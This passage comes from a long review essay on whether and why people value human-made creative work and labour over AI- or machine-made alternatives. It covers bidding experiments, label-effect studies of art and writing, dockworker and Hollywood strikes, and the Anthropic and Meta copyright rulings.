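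In the last experiment, 698 people chose between a robot vacuum and an ordinary one, and 53.3% took the robot. With a plain product description, people who scored one standard deviation higher on finding meaning in manual tasks were about 8 percentage points less likely to choose the robot. The difference disappeared when the description included a line saying that the robot would free up time for "more meaningful tasks and pursuits than cleaning". Maciejewska makes almost exactly this argument. Her remark oversimplifies, because some people would miss doing chores, but it seems to describe fairly well what would persuade those people to give them up.

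### A T-shirt that other people can't have

If buyers value human work partly because it is unusual, they might pay as much for an unusual thing that no particular person made. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) tested how much people will pay for something when others can't have it, but they did not compare human and machine work.

In the first experiment, people who had just earned $15 for another task could buy a custom T-shirt. Each person wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter drew a random price between $1 and $15. Anyone who had bid more than that price bought the shirt at the drawn price, not their own bid. Everyone else kept their money.

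With this method, buyers can't do better than to bid what the item is worth to them. Suppose the shirt is worth $6 to someone. If she bids $9 and the price turns out to be $8, she has to pay $2 more than the shirt is worth to her. If she bids $3 and the price is $5, she misses a shirt she would happily have bought.

In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to exclude one to three people at random from bidding, depending on the size of the group. The median bid among the rest was $5, compared with $2.50 in groups where everyone could bid. Imas is referring to this result when he writes that willingness to pay "roughly doubled". The average bid rose less, by nearly 50%. In a later online experiment with an art print, the median rose from $4 to $6 when people knew that a random 40% of participants would be unable to buy one. An increase of about half is therefore a safer summary than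 a doubling.

Imas and Madarász explain the increase with a model in which people enjoy having what others want and can't get. In simplified form, a person bids

$$b = v + \alpha \max(w - v,\ 0),$$

where $v$ is what the thing is worth to her for its own sake, $w$ is what it is worth to the keenest person shut out, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the motive. If the print is worth $4 to her and $10 to somebody who can't buy it, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, she bids $7. If the keenest person shut out would pay only $3, she bids $4, just as she would if nobody were shut out. (In practice she has to guess $w$, so the full model uses an average over what it might be.)

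The experiments mostly support this. In one, 446 people each bid for a print, knowing that up to three others might lose the chance to buy it. Among those who learned that the others wanted it at least as much as they did, the average bid rose from $3.67 when one other person was at risk of missing out to $4.35 when all three were. Bids didn't rise among those who learned that the others wanted it no more than they did. Even when the others were keener, only 51% bid more as more people risked missing out, while 29% didn't change their bids and 20% bid less.

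These bidders were anonymous and online, so they weren't showing off, which is the motive in Thorstein Veblen's account of the silver spoon. Imas and Madarász compare a real diamond with an indistinguishable fake. The fake would impress other people just as much, but its owner knows that nobody wants it.

The model leaves out attachments, such as that to a wedding ring, that don't depend on anyone else wanting the thing.

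### One print or many

Imas then ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel that did vary the maker. People bid for physical art prints that were described as made with different degrees of AI involvement. Imas reports that a human-made work gained 44% in value when there was one copy instead of many, while an AI-generated one gained 21%. He takes this as evidence that AI work seems endlessly reproducible to buyers, however few copies the seller says there are.

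These percentages compare bids for a unique print with bids for one of many copies, not bids for human prints with bids for AI prints. If people bid 10 coins for either kind when there are many copies, they would bid 14.40 for a unique human print and 12.10 for a unique AI one, and the human maker would add value only through exclusivity. If they instead bid 12 coins for a human print and 10 for an AI one when there are many copies, the unique prints would fetch 17.28 and 12.10, and the human maker would add 2 coins even without exclusivity. Both cases fit the published percentages, and Imas's essay doesn't include the bids that would show which is right.

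The 21% is informative in either case, because those bidders paid extra for a rare picture that an AI had generated.

### Saying and paying

Surveys of what people would pay can make the preference look much stronger. In *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2024), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. This figure is a share of people, whereas the 17% and the 44% measure money. The survey asked a yes-or-no question that named no price, so someone who would pay 1% more counts the same as someone who would pay double. There were only 70 respondents, mostly students, and they had just looked at artworks presented with signs of the effort behind them, which may have encouraged them to say yes.

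As in the opinion surveys, participants could also say "yes" without spending any money. In a shop, the same people would have to weigh who made the picture against its price and whether it suits the room, while a survey question draws attention only to who made it.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured opinions and payment in the same experiment. Their 654 participants judged a short story labelled as written by either a human or AI. They rated the content lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but were willing to give up just as much money and effort to finish the story, and spent as long reading it. People may mainly want to know how a story ends, whoever wrote it, while the owner of a print is reminded of its origin whenever they look at it. The result therefore doesn't contradict the print auctions, but it does show that people can think less of AI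 work without offering less for it.

There is little evidence yet from real markets. Cara, a website where artists show their portfolios, doesn't allow AI-generated work, so at least some artists want a separate space. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) points out that this is not evidence of a lasting price difference. The paper distinguishes an ordinary premium for human work from a Veblen effect, in which a higher price makes more people want a product. According to the paper, nobody has yet systematically documented a Veblen effect for human-made goods competing with AI.

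### The person or the scarcity

Whether buyers value human labour or only rarity matters a great deal to workers, because a company can create scarcity without employing anyone, for example by printing one copy of a generated picture and deleting the file. If buyers wanted only scarcity, the exclusivity premium would do little to support the jobs that Imas expects in the relational sector.

The experiments suggest that buyers value both exclusivity and human labour. People paid more for a T-shirt merely because others couldn't have it. But they also preferred a human-designed skull for teaching anatomy, where uniqueness hardly mattered and a printer could have made any number of copies. They even tended to prefer a human for tattoo removal, though some may not have believed the promise of identical results. Fuchs, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) showed in *The value of making producers personal*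 that firms can benefit from telling customers about the people who make their products. Learning a maker's name doesn't make a product scarcer, although it may make each item feel more special.

A direct test would sell mugs that differ in who made them and whether more can be made. A person makes half of them and a machine makes the other half, and the experimenters choose pairs that people can't tell apart. For each kind of mug, they tell some bidders that theirs is the only one and that nobody will make another. They could destroy the machine's mould to make this believable. They tell the other bidders that anyone can order as many as they like at a fixed price, including from the potter. Everyone bids by the method used for the T-shirts. The explanations predict different bids, shown here in coins with invented amounts.

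| What buyers want | Machine, many | Machine, only one | Human, many | Human, only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only scarcity | 10 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Only a human maker | 10 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Both, separately | 10 | 14 | 14 | 18 |
| Scarcity, but they half doubt the machine's | 10 | 12 | 10 | 14 |

The third column of bids is the most useful. If people still pay more for a human mug that anyone can order, scarcity can't be the reason. The last row resembles the pattern in the prints, assuming human and AI prints fetch the same price when there are many copies. Asking bidders whether they believe the promise about copies would help identify it.

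Each bidder should see only one mug. Columbia Business School describes an experiment in which people valued human art more highly when they could compare it with AI art, but not when AI wasn't mentioned. The experiments with skull posters and glasses both presented the two options together, which may have made the preference look stronger than it would be in a shop that sells only one kind. The experimenters should also ask bidders how much they think they could resell the mug for, since they might see a unique piece as an investment.

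Bids in the online print experiment had a standard deviation of about $3.40. With that much variation, the test would need roughly 360 bidders for each of the four mugs to give it an 80% chance of detecting that scarcity adds $1 more to bids for a human-made mug than for a machine-made one. The trial registered in *Valuing AI Art* (Heinrich, 2026) already has half of this design. It auctions art prints and mugs with poems on them, and varies whether bidders learn that a person or an AI made the picture or the poem. Adding the promise about copies would complete the design.

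Experiments with mugs can't settle the question for services, where scarcity works differently. A patient's preference for a human nurse is unlikely to grow stronger because the patient in the next bed has a robot. If she would pay extra for the nurse even in a hospital with nurses to spare, exclusivity is a poor explanation for the premium, and she is probably paying for something closer to trust or company.

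## Experiments on art and writing labelled as human or AI

A handmade mug usually differs a little from a factory one, so someone who prefers it may just like its shape better. With a picture or a poem, researchers can show everyone the same work and change only what they say about who made it. If people rate a poem higher when they think a human wrote it, the words can't explain the difference in ratings, which is called the label effect.

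In *Where does the bias begin?*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed 65 people 20 pairs of AI-generated paintings. The paintings in each pair had a similar subject and style, but one was labelled as human-made and the other as AI-made. As with the skull posters, the researchers swapped the labels between participants. To keep the false labels believable, they used only paintings that students in an earlier test couldn't reliably identify as AI-made.

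The paintings averaged 5.29 on a scale from 1 to 7 under the human label and 4.87 under the AI label, a real but modest gap of 0.42 points. The same people liked paintings of recognisable things 0.84 points more than abstract ones, which is twice the difference the label made.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that showing the two labels side by side probably enlarged the gap. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, also found that the method matters. They found a preference for human art when 102 people had to choose between two works, but did not reliably detect it in a separate test in which 250 people used rating scales.

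### How much a label changes

In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, De Rooij (2025) pooled the results of experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024. He sorted people's responses into three kinds and found that the AI label had a negative effect on each.

| Kind of response | Examples | Studies | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Colour, shape | 6 | Small |
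| Emotion and value | Beauty, awe, liking | 27 | Small |
| Knowledge and meaning | Creativity, profundity, skill | 26 | Moderate |

By convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation and a moderate one about half. Suppose two people rate the same picture, one told it was made by a human and the other told it was made by AI. If labels made no difference, the person given the human label would give the higher rating half the time, ignoring ties. A small effect raises this to about 56%, and a moderate one to about 64%. So a label will seldom make somebody hate a picture they would otherwise have loved, but it could easily decide which of two similar pictures wins a prize.

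The effect on perception is the strangest, since a label can't make a picture less colourful. People may actually see the picture differently, or they may rate it lower on every question once they like it less. With only six studies, it is hard to tell which.

The size of the effect varied a lot between studies. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that it was stronger among older participants and in experiments run online than in laboratories or galleries. De Rooij reads the age difference as a possible generational shift, which would mean the bias will fade. But people may also come to care more about human makers as they get older, in which case today's young viewers will develop the bias too. The age and setting differences could also partly overlap, because laboratory participants are often students.

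The bias in judgements of meaning was smaller for pictures of recognisable things than for abstract art, but the bias in emotional responses was larger.

De Rooij told Dolan that many of the experiments present AI as an artist working alone, whereas artists mostly use it as a material. Some participants may therefore have been reacting to the idea of machines replacing artists, which might never occur to a gallery visitor looking at an artist's AI-assisted print.

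### Sixteen experiments with poems and stories

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 experiments that looked for a way to remove the label effect. They ran them between March 2023 and June 2024 with 27,491 people. In most of them, participants read a short piece by ChatGPT labelled as written by either an AI or a person. The person was usually a participant in an earlier study, so fame can't explain why readers preferred the human label. On average, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. A story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7.

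The researchers first varied the writing, using poems and prose, happy and sad subjects, and first- and third-person narration. They also tried stories about people, animals, aliens and robots, on the theory that readers would mind an AI author less if the story was less human. The AI label hurt stories about aliens less in one experiment, but not when the researchers repeated it with new stories.

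The researchers then tried to change how people thought about the author. Some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, and others judged the text on quality and coherence instead of artistry. Neither made a clear difference. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a portrait increased the penalty in one experiment, but two repeats with similar or stronger descriptions found no such effect, so the first result was probably due to chance.

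ChatGPT's stories may have been poor, and the label may merely have drawn attention to this. The last experiment therefore gave 1,572 people prize-winning stories from 2018 to 2022, presumably written without AI. The AI label still lowered the stories' appeal, and telling readers that a person had written the story using an AI model lowered it by almost exactly the same amount.

That is surprising, because people in surveys say they mind AI much less when it helps an artist than when it works alone. Survey respondents may be imagining an artist in charge, whereas a reader who learns only that somebody used an AI model can't tell whether it corrected the punctuation or invented the plot, and may assume it did most of the work. Experiments could test more fairly whether people give credit for the human share by using labels that specify how much the AI did.

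### Effort, intention and pride in being human

Perhaps people rate AI work lower because it seems to take no effort. When Raj and colleagues compared readers who gave a story the same score for effort, the penalty disappeared, and in one experiment the readers who believed an AI wrote the story rated it slightly higher. *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which viewers became less biased after watching videos of robots physically producing the art. Robots don't get tired, so those viewers may have wanted to see somebody or something at work more than proof of a struggle.

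Another possibility is that people look for an intention behind a work and assume that an AI has none. In the theoretical paper *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, Dolese (2026) argues that viewers value a picture partly as the trace of a person making it, and can't easily reconstruct such a history for generated work. An experiment with 250 participants in *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* fits this. Participants attributed much less sensitivity to the artist when they thought the artist was an AI (0.66 standard deviations less), but the emotion they reported feeling fell by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. An earlier experiment in the same paper did find that people reported less emotion when they thought the artist was an AI, so the label may affect feelings too.

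Wang and colleagues tested whether the bias needs time to develop. In their second experiment, some of the 126 students saw each painting for half a second while keeping a four-digit number in mind, and then rated it quickly. The others looked at each painting for at least five seconds and thought about it before rating it. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.11 points in the hurried group and by 0.45 points in the other group.

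This suggests that people aren't simply repelled by the word "AI". But the two groups also answered different questions. The researchers told the hurried students to rate visual appeal from a first impression, and told the others to consider "the intended creative meaning". People who think an AI has no intentions will naturally find less to admire in its work when told to consider what it intended.

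A third experiment added about 30 words of commentary to each painting for some of its 127 participants. One text described a figure alone in a snowy forest and suggested that the greys might evoke stillness or longing. The texts cut the penalty for the AI label from 0.40 points to 0.12, even though they never mentioned a maker or anyone's intention. Viewers may have rated AI-labelled paintings lower partly because they expected only a human painter to give them something to think about. The texts seemed to work by making the paintings more interesting rather than more pleasant. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review, describes the same pattern in older studies of human art, where background information increased non-experts' interest and understanding more than their pleasure.

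Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023), in *Defending humankind*, propose that AI art threatens people's belief that humans are special. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, people liked the same work less, found it less creative and felt less awe when they thought an AI had made it. The bias was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

That last result is weaker evidence of a threat than it seems, because anyone who believes that only humans can be creative must, to be consistent, call an AI picture less creative, whether or not it upsets them. The headline of UBC's *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023) therefore overstates the result. In two experiments, Raj and colleagues measured how threatened readers felt, and this feeling did not account for the penalty.

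Language models also show the bias. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals, 2025) compared how authorship labels affected people and AI systems judging the same literary passages. A human label shifted people's preferences by 13.7 percentage points and the AI systems' by 34.3. Wounded human pride is an unlikely explanation for the larger shift. The models probably learned the bias from text that people wrote, which suggests that a preference for human authors can spread as a convention among readers who have never thought about it.

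Raj and colleagues favour authenticity as the explanation. In every experiment that measured it, readers found the work less authentic under the AI label, and the penalty vanished among readers who judged it equally authentic. However, people gave these ratings after seeing the label, so someone who disliked the idea of an AI author may have rated the story lower on both appeal and authenticity. Calling a story inauthentic also nearly restates the complaint. Effort and intention are more useful explanations, because researchers can vary what people know about each and see whether the ratings change.

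### Learning how generated pictures are made

Ionela Bara, a researcher at ETH Zurich, found that one kind of information about AI art made people more critical of it. Ignorance about the technology could also explain the bias, but then information should reduce it. Her Scientific American article, *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, describes three experiments with 100 people each. In the first, everyone saw AI-generated landscapes and portraits in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half also read a short text explaining that such systems learn from a large collection of artworks, with descriptions that include artists' names, and then produce new images on request.

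People who had read the text thought it less acceptable to make such pictures, especially when somebody earned money or acclaim from them. Bara writes that the pictures' aesthetic appeal did not change, but the abstract of the underlying paper, *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, reports that it also fell where money and artistic status were involved.

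Her second experiment tested whether success would make up for this. Participants who knew how the pictures were made also learned that some had been exhibited in galleries, sold or praised. None of this made the pictures clearly more acceptable. A third experiment, which measured how quickly people matched pictures with words such as "good" and "bad", found no reliable automatic preference for human art. Bara concludes that people learn their moral resistance over time. That may be right, but failing to find a preference among 100 people is weak evidence that there isn't one.

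The text was specifically about the software learning from other artists' work, and people read it just before or after looking at close imitations of one artist. They may have objected to the copying rather than to the use of a machine. A text about how many hours somebody had spent adjusting the prompts might have had the opposite effect.

### Fifty pictures without labels

Outside experiments, pictures often come with no label. Without one, viewers don't seem to find generated pictures worse to look at. Van Hees (2023), in *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, showed people 50 human-made pictures, each paired with a generated picture in the same style, without saying where any of them came from. On the whole, people preferred the generated ones.

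In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten ran a much larger test. It published 50 pictures, 24 by humans and 26 by AI, and asked readers which were which. The organiser had chosen well-regarded human works and left out generated pictures with obvious faults, such as malformed hands. The median reader got 60% right, where guessing would give 50%.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of all 11,123 readers who took part. Of these, 9,152 had both named a favourite picture and judged who made it. They thought a human had made their favourite 76.6% of the time, while readers with other favourites thought this of the same pictures 54.6% of the time.

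Some people may say "human" more readily than others, and some pictures look more human to everyone. To allow for both, Chen and colleagues fitted the formula

$$H_{ij} = \beta F_{ij} + \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

$H_{ij}$ is 1 if person $i$ judged picture $j$ to be human-made and 0 otherwise, and $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the picture was that person's favourite and 0 otherwise. $\alpha_i$ allows for how often the person says "human", $\gamma_j$ for how human the picture looks to people in general, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ for everything else. The estimate of $\beta$ is 22.1 percentage points. So if a typical person would otherwise have a 60% chance of judging a picture to be human-made, the chance rises to about 82% when it is their favourite.

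The link appeared for every one of the 50 pictures. It was about as strong for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), and no weaker among the 4,704 readers who had seen none of the pictures before, so it can't come only from people loving famous paintings they recognise. It was still 19 to 20 points when each favourite was compared only with similar-looking pictures, so it doesn't come mainly from fans of a style calling everything in that style human.

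Disliking AI art did little to help readers avoid it. Among those most negative about it, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, when 52% of all the pictures were AI-made. Four in five of that 47% thought a human had made their favourite. Among those most positive about AI art, 60% chose an AI-made picture, and 56% of that 60% thought a human had made it.

The difference in belief is partly because the critics chose AI pictures that looked more human-made to everybody. But even when both groups chose the same picture, the critics were about 9 points more likely to think it was human-made. The critics were the most accurate opinion group overall, with 63.9% right, so this wasn't simply because they were bad at the test.

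The readers were volunteers from a single blog, probably more interested in AI than most people, and the pictures were deliberately hard to tell apart. The readers gave their opinion of AI art only after the test, so the pictures could have influenced it. Still, the result shows that a person can sincerely dislike AI art as a category and be delighted by an example of it, which isn't inconsistent if they think a human painted it.

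### Which came first, the liking or the belief

Believing that a human made a picture might lead people to like it more. The label experiments show that this can happen, and readers named their favourite only after judging whether each picture was made by a human or AI, so they may have chosen from those they already thought were human-made. If so, the link between believing a picture was human-made and choosing it as a favourite should be strongest among people who care most about human authorship. It was 24.8 points among the readers most negative about AI art and 16.6 among the most positive.

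Liking a picture could also lead people to judge it human-made, since someone who is moved by it may think that only a person could have made it. This would explain why there was still a sizeable link among people who admire AI art. Some readers said openly that they reasoned this way, and one gave the explanation "it has a gorgeous composition". Readers judged a picture to be human-made 80% of the time when their explanation mentioned beauty, soul or meaning, compared with 22% when they called it something like generic or soulless. But under 2% of the explanations contained words of praise, so few people gave this as their reason.

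In one poetry experiment, readers rated each poem before guessing its author. Hedrih (2025), in *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry*, reported the experiment's best-known result, that people couldn't tell AI poems from human ones and tended to rate the AI poems more favourably. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data for 230 readers who had been told nothing about authorship. Each had read five poems by human poets, including Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and five that ChatGPT had written in the styles of other poets.

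Readers rated the AI poems higher for quality than the human ones, with averages of 5.30 and 4.18 on a 7-point scale. Yet with each extra point they gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call it human. Quality was therefore a misleading sign of human authorship in this set. Readers judged 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human ones to be human-written, and were right slightly less than half the time.

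Other readers in the experiment were told who had written the poems. Those who thought they were reading named poets rated the same poems 0.81 points higher than those who thought they were reading an AI. Readers who weren't told showed a similar gap, rating poems they guessed were human-written 0.89 points higher than poems they guessed were AI-written. This similarity is consistent with the idea that readers like a poem more when they believe a human wrote it. However, the human label included a poet's name, so some of the 0.81 points may reflect respect for poets such as Shakespeare.

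The order of the questions doesn't show whether one judgement influenced the other. Readers knew from the start that the study was about authorship, so they could have guessed from the first line whether a poem was human or AI and rated it accordingly. They may also have wanted their two answers to agree. Another possibility is that some quality of a work, such as a sense that every detail is deliberate, makes it seem both better and more human.

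Chen and colleagues suggest testing the explanations by showing people pictures while pleasant music plays and reminding half of them that the music may be lifting their mood. If people treat pleasure as evidence of a human maker, the reminder should weaken the link between liking a picture and believing a person made it, because the music offers another explanation for the pleasure. If believing a person made a picture makes people like it more, the reminder should have little effect on that link.

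### Prejudice or a reasonable preference

The experiments show both prejudice and reasonable responses to labels. A label effect is a prejudice if the label makes people misjudge something it has no bearing on, and reasonable if the label gives them information they care about, like the news in Dutton's story that engineers had sped up the pianist's recording.

Labels have the largest effects on ratings of creativity, skill and meaning, which are partly judgements about the maker. If nobody painted a picture, a viewer is not mistaken to lower her estimate of the painter's skill. The bias also seems to grow when people take time to think, which would be surprising if it were only a reflex, though people can also use that time to justify a prejudice.

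People also care which human made something. Behavioral Scientist's *When Robots Paint* describes an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Winner in which some participants thought an artist had made a copy of their own artwork, and others thought an assistant had made it. Participants valued the copy less if they thought it was the assistant's, even though the artist had signed it and it would sell for the same price. No machine was involved, so hostility to machines can't explain this preference. Winner calls the belief behind it magical, so she might not consider it reasonable.

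The effect on perceived colour looks much more like prejudice, as do the lower ratings for the quality of identical text. The 30-word commentaries removed most of the penalty even though the AI label stayed in place, so much of the penalty can't have come from a settled wish for a human painter. Those viewers had apparently assumed that an AI picture contained nothing worth looking for, and changed their minds when someone pointed something out.

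An experiment could show people that they rated the same poems lower under the AI label, then let them change their scores. People who had cared about the author would presumably keep their lower scores for sincerity but revise those for rhythm. Researchers could also vary how much the AI had done, from checking the spelling to writing everything. The penalty should grow with the AI's share if it reflects a reasonable preference, but stay about the same if it reflects a prejudice against the word "AI". The results for the prize-winning stories fit the second pattern so far, but readers didn't know how much the AI had supposedly contributed.

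Ratings are also weak evidence of what people would give up. In one experiment by Raj and colleagues, readers could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece, and the label had no detectable effect on their choices. It also had no detectable effect on payments in Abel and Johnson's story experiment, even among the 36% of readers who said they valued human writing more. Choices over such small sums may not predict larger purchases, such as an art print.

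People also made almost all of these judgements within minutes of first seeing the work. A label might matter less, or more, after a picture has hung on someone's wall for a year. De Rooij is now studying the bias in galleries and museums, but those visits last only an hour or two. Researchers could test longer exposure by giving people framed prints labelled as human or AI work and offering to buy them back a year later.

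## Labour and copyright disputes: dockworkers, screenwriters and authors

Strikers give up wages and people who sue can spend years in court, so their demands are better evidence of what they care about than survey answers. But those demands may leave out some of their concerns, because a union can bargain only over things an employer controls, and an author can sue only over a wrong that the law recognises. A novelist has no claim in an American court merely because she believes that people should write novels, but she may have one if a company copied her books.

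Objections to machine-made creative work usually combine four complaints: makers lose income, companies use past work without consent or pay, machines imitate particular people, such as actors, and the work has no human author. The last complaint holds that a person should have written the script even if no writer loses income. Dockworkers, Hollywood writers and actors, and book authors have all fought over machines in recent years, but they did not all make the same complaints.

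### Cranes and containers

In September 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers threatened to close the US ports on the East and Gulf Coasts, which handle roughly half the country's ship cargo. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), wanted much higher wages and a total ban on automating cranes, gates and container movements, according to Fortune (2024). They walked out on 1 October, and Hsu (2024), in *Striking dockworkers want a complete ban on automation*, reported from the picket line in Baltimore that the union wanted people, not machines, to move the containers.

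The strike ended after three days, when the employers offered a 62% rise over six years. This would take the top hourly wage from $39 to $63, but only if the two sides also agreed on automation by 15 January, as Fortune (2025) explained. The union was therefore prepared to strike again over machines with a large pay rise already on the table. Better wages for the people who kept their jobs did not answer its worry about the jobs that would disappear. (A union also has its own reason to worry, since it loses a member with each job.)

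The employers argued that American ports were falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. The ILA replied that it had always supported modernisation that increased volumes and efficiency, and accused the employers of bringing up semi-automation after promising not to. In December the president-elect, Donald Trump, sided with the union. He wrote that the money saved by automation was "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm" it caused workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Backs US Dockworkers Poised to Strike Over Automation* (2024).

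The union did not get its total ban. The contract, published by the employers' alliance, USMX, rules out remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes and fully automated terminals and equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction". Ports can introduce other technology once they have agreed staffing levels with the union. If they can't agree, the question goes to an arbitrator after about six months, and the arbitrator's decision is final. A port that breaks these rules must pay $10,000 a day into a local fund for workers.

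Arbitration probably matters more to the employers than it may seem. Fortune (2024) reports that the previous contract ruled out semi-automated equipment "until both parties agree" on staffing and protections. As written, that let the union block a machine indefinitely.

The contract lets ports remotely operate the cranes that stack containers in the yard, but requires at least one operator per crane whenever the port is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Suppose a yard has 20 of these cranes and one person could safely run four from a screen. The port would need only 5 operators but must use 20 at those times. At $63 an hour, the extra 15 cost $945 an hour. The port therefore loses much of the labour saving from remote operation and cannot pass that part on to customers.

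An older part of the contract deals with an earlier machine, the shipping container. Dockworkers used to load loose cargo by hand, but containers let other people pack it far from the port. Since 1960 shipping companies have paid a royalty on cargo in containers that ILA members did not pack or unpack. Five such charges now add up to as much as $5.35 a ton. If a container holds 10 tons of shirts weighing 200 grams each, the charges come to about a tenth of a cent per shirt. The money compensates dockworkers as a group through extra wages, health care and holidays, but people the port never hired because cargo arrived already packed get nothing.

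Union members ratified the deal in February 2025, and it runs until 30 September 2030. It covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. Unlike the Luddites, these workers could strike legally, and a strike could stop a large part of the country's trade.

### Whose side the public took

On the second day of the dock strike, YouGov (2024) asked 3,409 American adults which side they were more inclined to take. No answer drew more than 46%, so neither the union nor the employers had majority support. In a US Chamber of Commerce poll of 1,467 voters, reported in FreightWaves' *Poll by US Chamber finds voters want Biden to halt potential port strike*, 57% wanted the government to keep the ports open while talks continued. The Chamber represents employers, and support for keeping the ports open does not necessarily mean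 support for automated cranes.

Hollywood's strikers had clearer public support. The dispute began in May 2023, with writers and actors seeking better pay and protection against AI. In a poll of 1,146 American adults that September, reported by AP, 55% sided with the strikers and only 3% with the studios.

The gap in public support between dockworkers and screenwriters may have little to do with art, since a port strike can delay people's shopping while a film strike mostly delays films. The pollsters also worded their questions differently. Car workers make a better comparison, because the pollster behind the Hollywood figures asked about their strike a month later. Fewer than 55% of people supported them, but only 9% sided with the car companies, PBS reported. Few people sided with the employer in either dispute, but the writers and actors had more support than the car workers.

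### What writers and actors wanted

Screenwriters wanted to stop studios from replacing them with AI, and actors wanted a say over digital versions of themselves. About half of Americans thought it would be good to prevent studios from replacing writers with AI, according to AP-NORC's *Half of the public approve writers and actors striking against Hollywood studios* (2023). Half also thought it would be bad to use AI even to help write films and television. Yet many said they wouldn't consider cancelling a streaming service or boycotting anything to support the strikers.

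Another 2023 poll, described in We Are Actors' *Poll Shows 67% of Americans Surveyed Support the WGA and SAG-AFTRA Strikes*, found higher support for both demands. It found that 74% would bar studios from replacing writers with AI, and 85% agreed that any use of actors' likenesses by AI should require their consent and fair pay. Differences in wording may explain why the figure for writers is so much higher than AP-NORC's. Comparing the two results within this poll is more useful because the same people answered both questions, and more of them supported actors' rights over their likenesses than protection for writers from competition.

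A studio that generates an actor's face uses something that identifies her, and viewers may believe she chose to appear in the scene, but a generated script needn't resemble any particular writer's work. The actor's complaint has little to do with whether machines should make films, because she could object in the same way if a human impressionist pretended to be her in an advertisement.

The writers' demand is harder to classify because a rule against replacing them both protects their income and keeps people writing the scripts. Support for the rule therefore doesn't show which of the two matters more to supporters. When the public was asked for the primary reason for the strikes, 16% named AI, while 33% named pay for streaming shows and another 33% named pay and benefits. But almost two thirds of adults in a Los Angeles Times (2023) poll thought the unions were justified in making AI a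 central demand.

### Seven million pirated books

In the authors' best-known case, three writers sued Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, in 2024. Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California found in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, often second-hand, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

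American law allows some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use. Judges consider four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use that serves a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to qualify.

On 23 June 2025 Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. He also allowed the scanning of printed books that Anthropic had bought. But he did not extend fair use to the pirated library, because the company had kept those copies for general use and each one had displaced a sale.

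Under this ruling, whether authors can demand money depends on how a company got their books. If it buys a second-hand novel for a few dollars, scans it and trains a model on it, only the seller gets paid. The novelist may feel just as wronged as if the company had pirated the book, since nobody asked her permission in either case.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the settlement's approval to July 2026. The settlement covered only past liability for pirated works, as Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* explains, so Mills's description of it as a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material is misleading. Divided by seven million copies, the settlement would come to about $214 each, but the average per title is higher because the libraries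 contained many duplicates, including five copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*.

### Can a flood of new books be an injury?

The authors suing Anthropic also argued that AI would produce an explosion of books competing with theirs. Alsup assumed it would, but replied that people could say the same of teaching schoolchildren to write well. In his view, copyright exists to encourage original works, not to protect authors from competition.

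Two days later another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, called that comparison "inapt". He was ruling on a suit by thirteen authors against Meta, which had trained its Llama models on their books. In the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), he wrote that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person produce countless competing works very quickly. He thought so many competing works could destroy the incentive to write, which copyright is supposed to preserve, even if no machine-written book copied a sentence from a human one. He called this harm market dilution.

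The authors nevertheless lost, because they had mostly argued other points. They said Llama could reproduce passages from their books, but neither side's expert got it to reproduce more than 50 words. They also said Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Both judges rejected that argument, and Chhabria explained that it was circular, because the authors could charge such a fee only if the law gave them a right to it, which was the question he had to decide.

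To win on market dilution, the authors needed evidence that Llama could write competing books, that buyers would choose those books over theirs, and that their sales would fall as a result. They also had to measure that loss against a world in which AI exists but nobody trains it on copyrighted books. For example, human-written romances might earn $100 if there were no AI, $80 if they competed with a model trained only on books out of copyright, and $70 if they competed with one also trained on copyrighted books. The harm that counts in court would be $10, because the other $20 would be lost even if no model were trained on copyrighted books.

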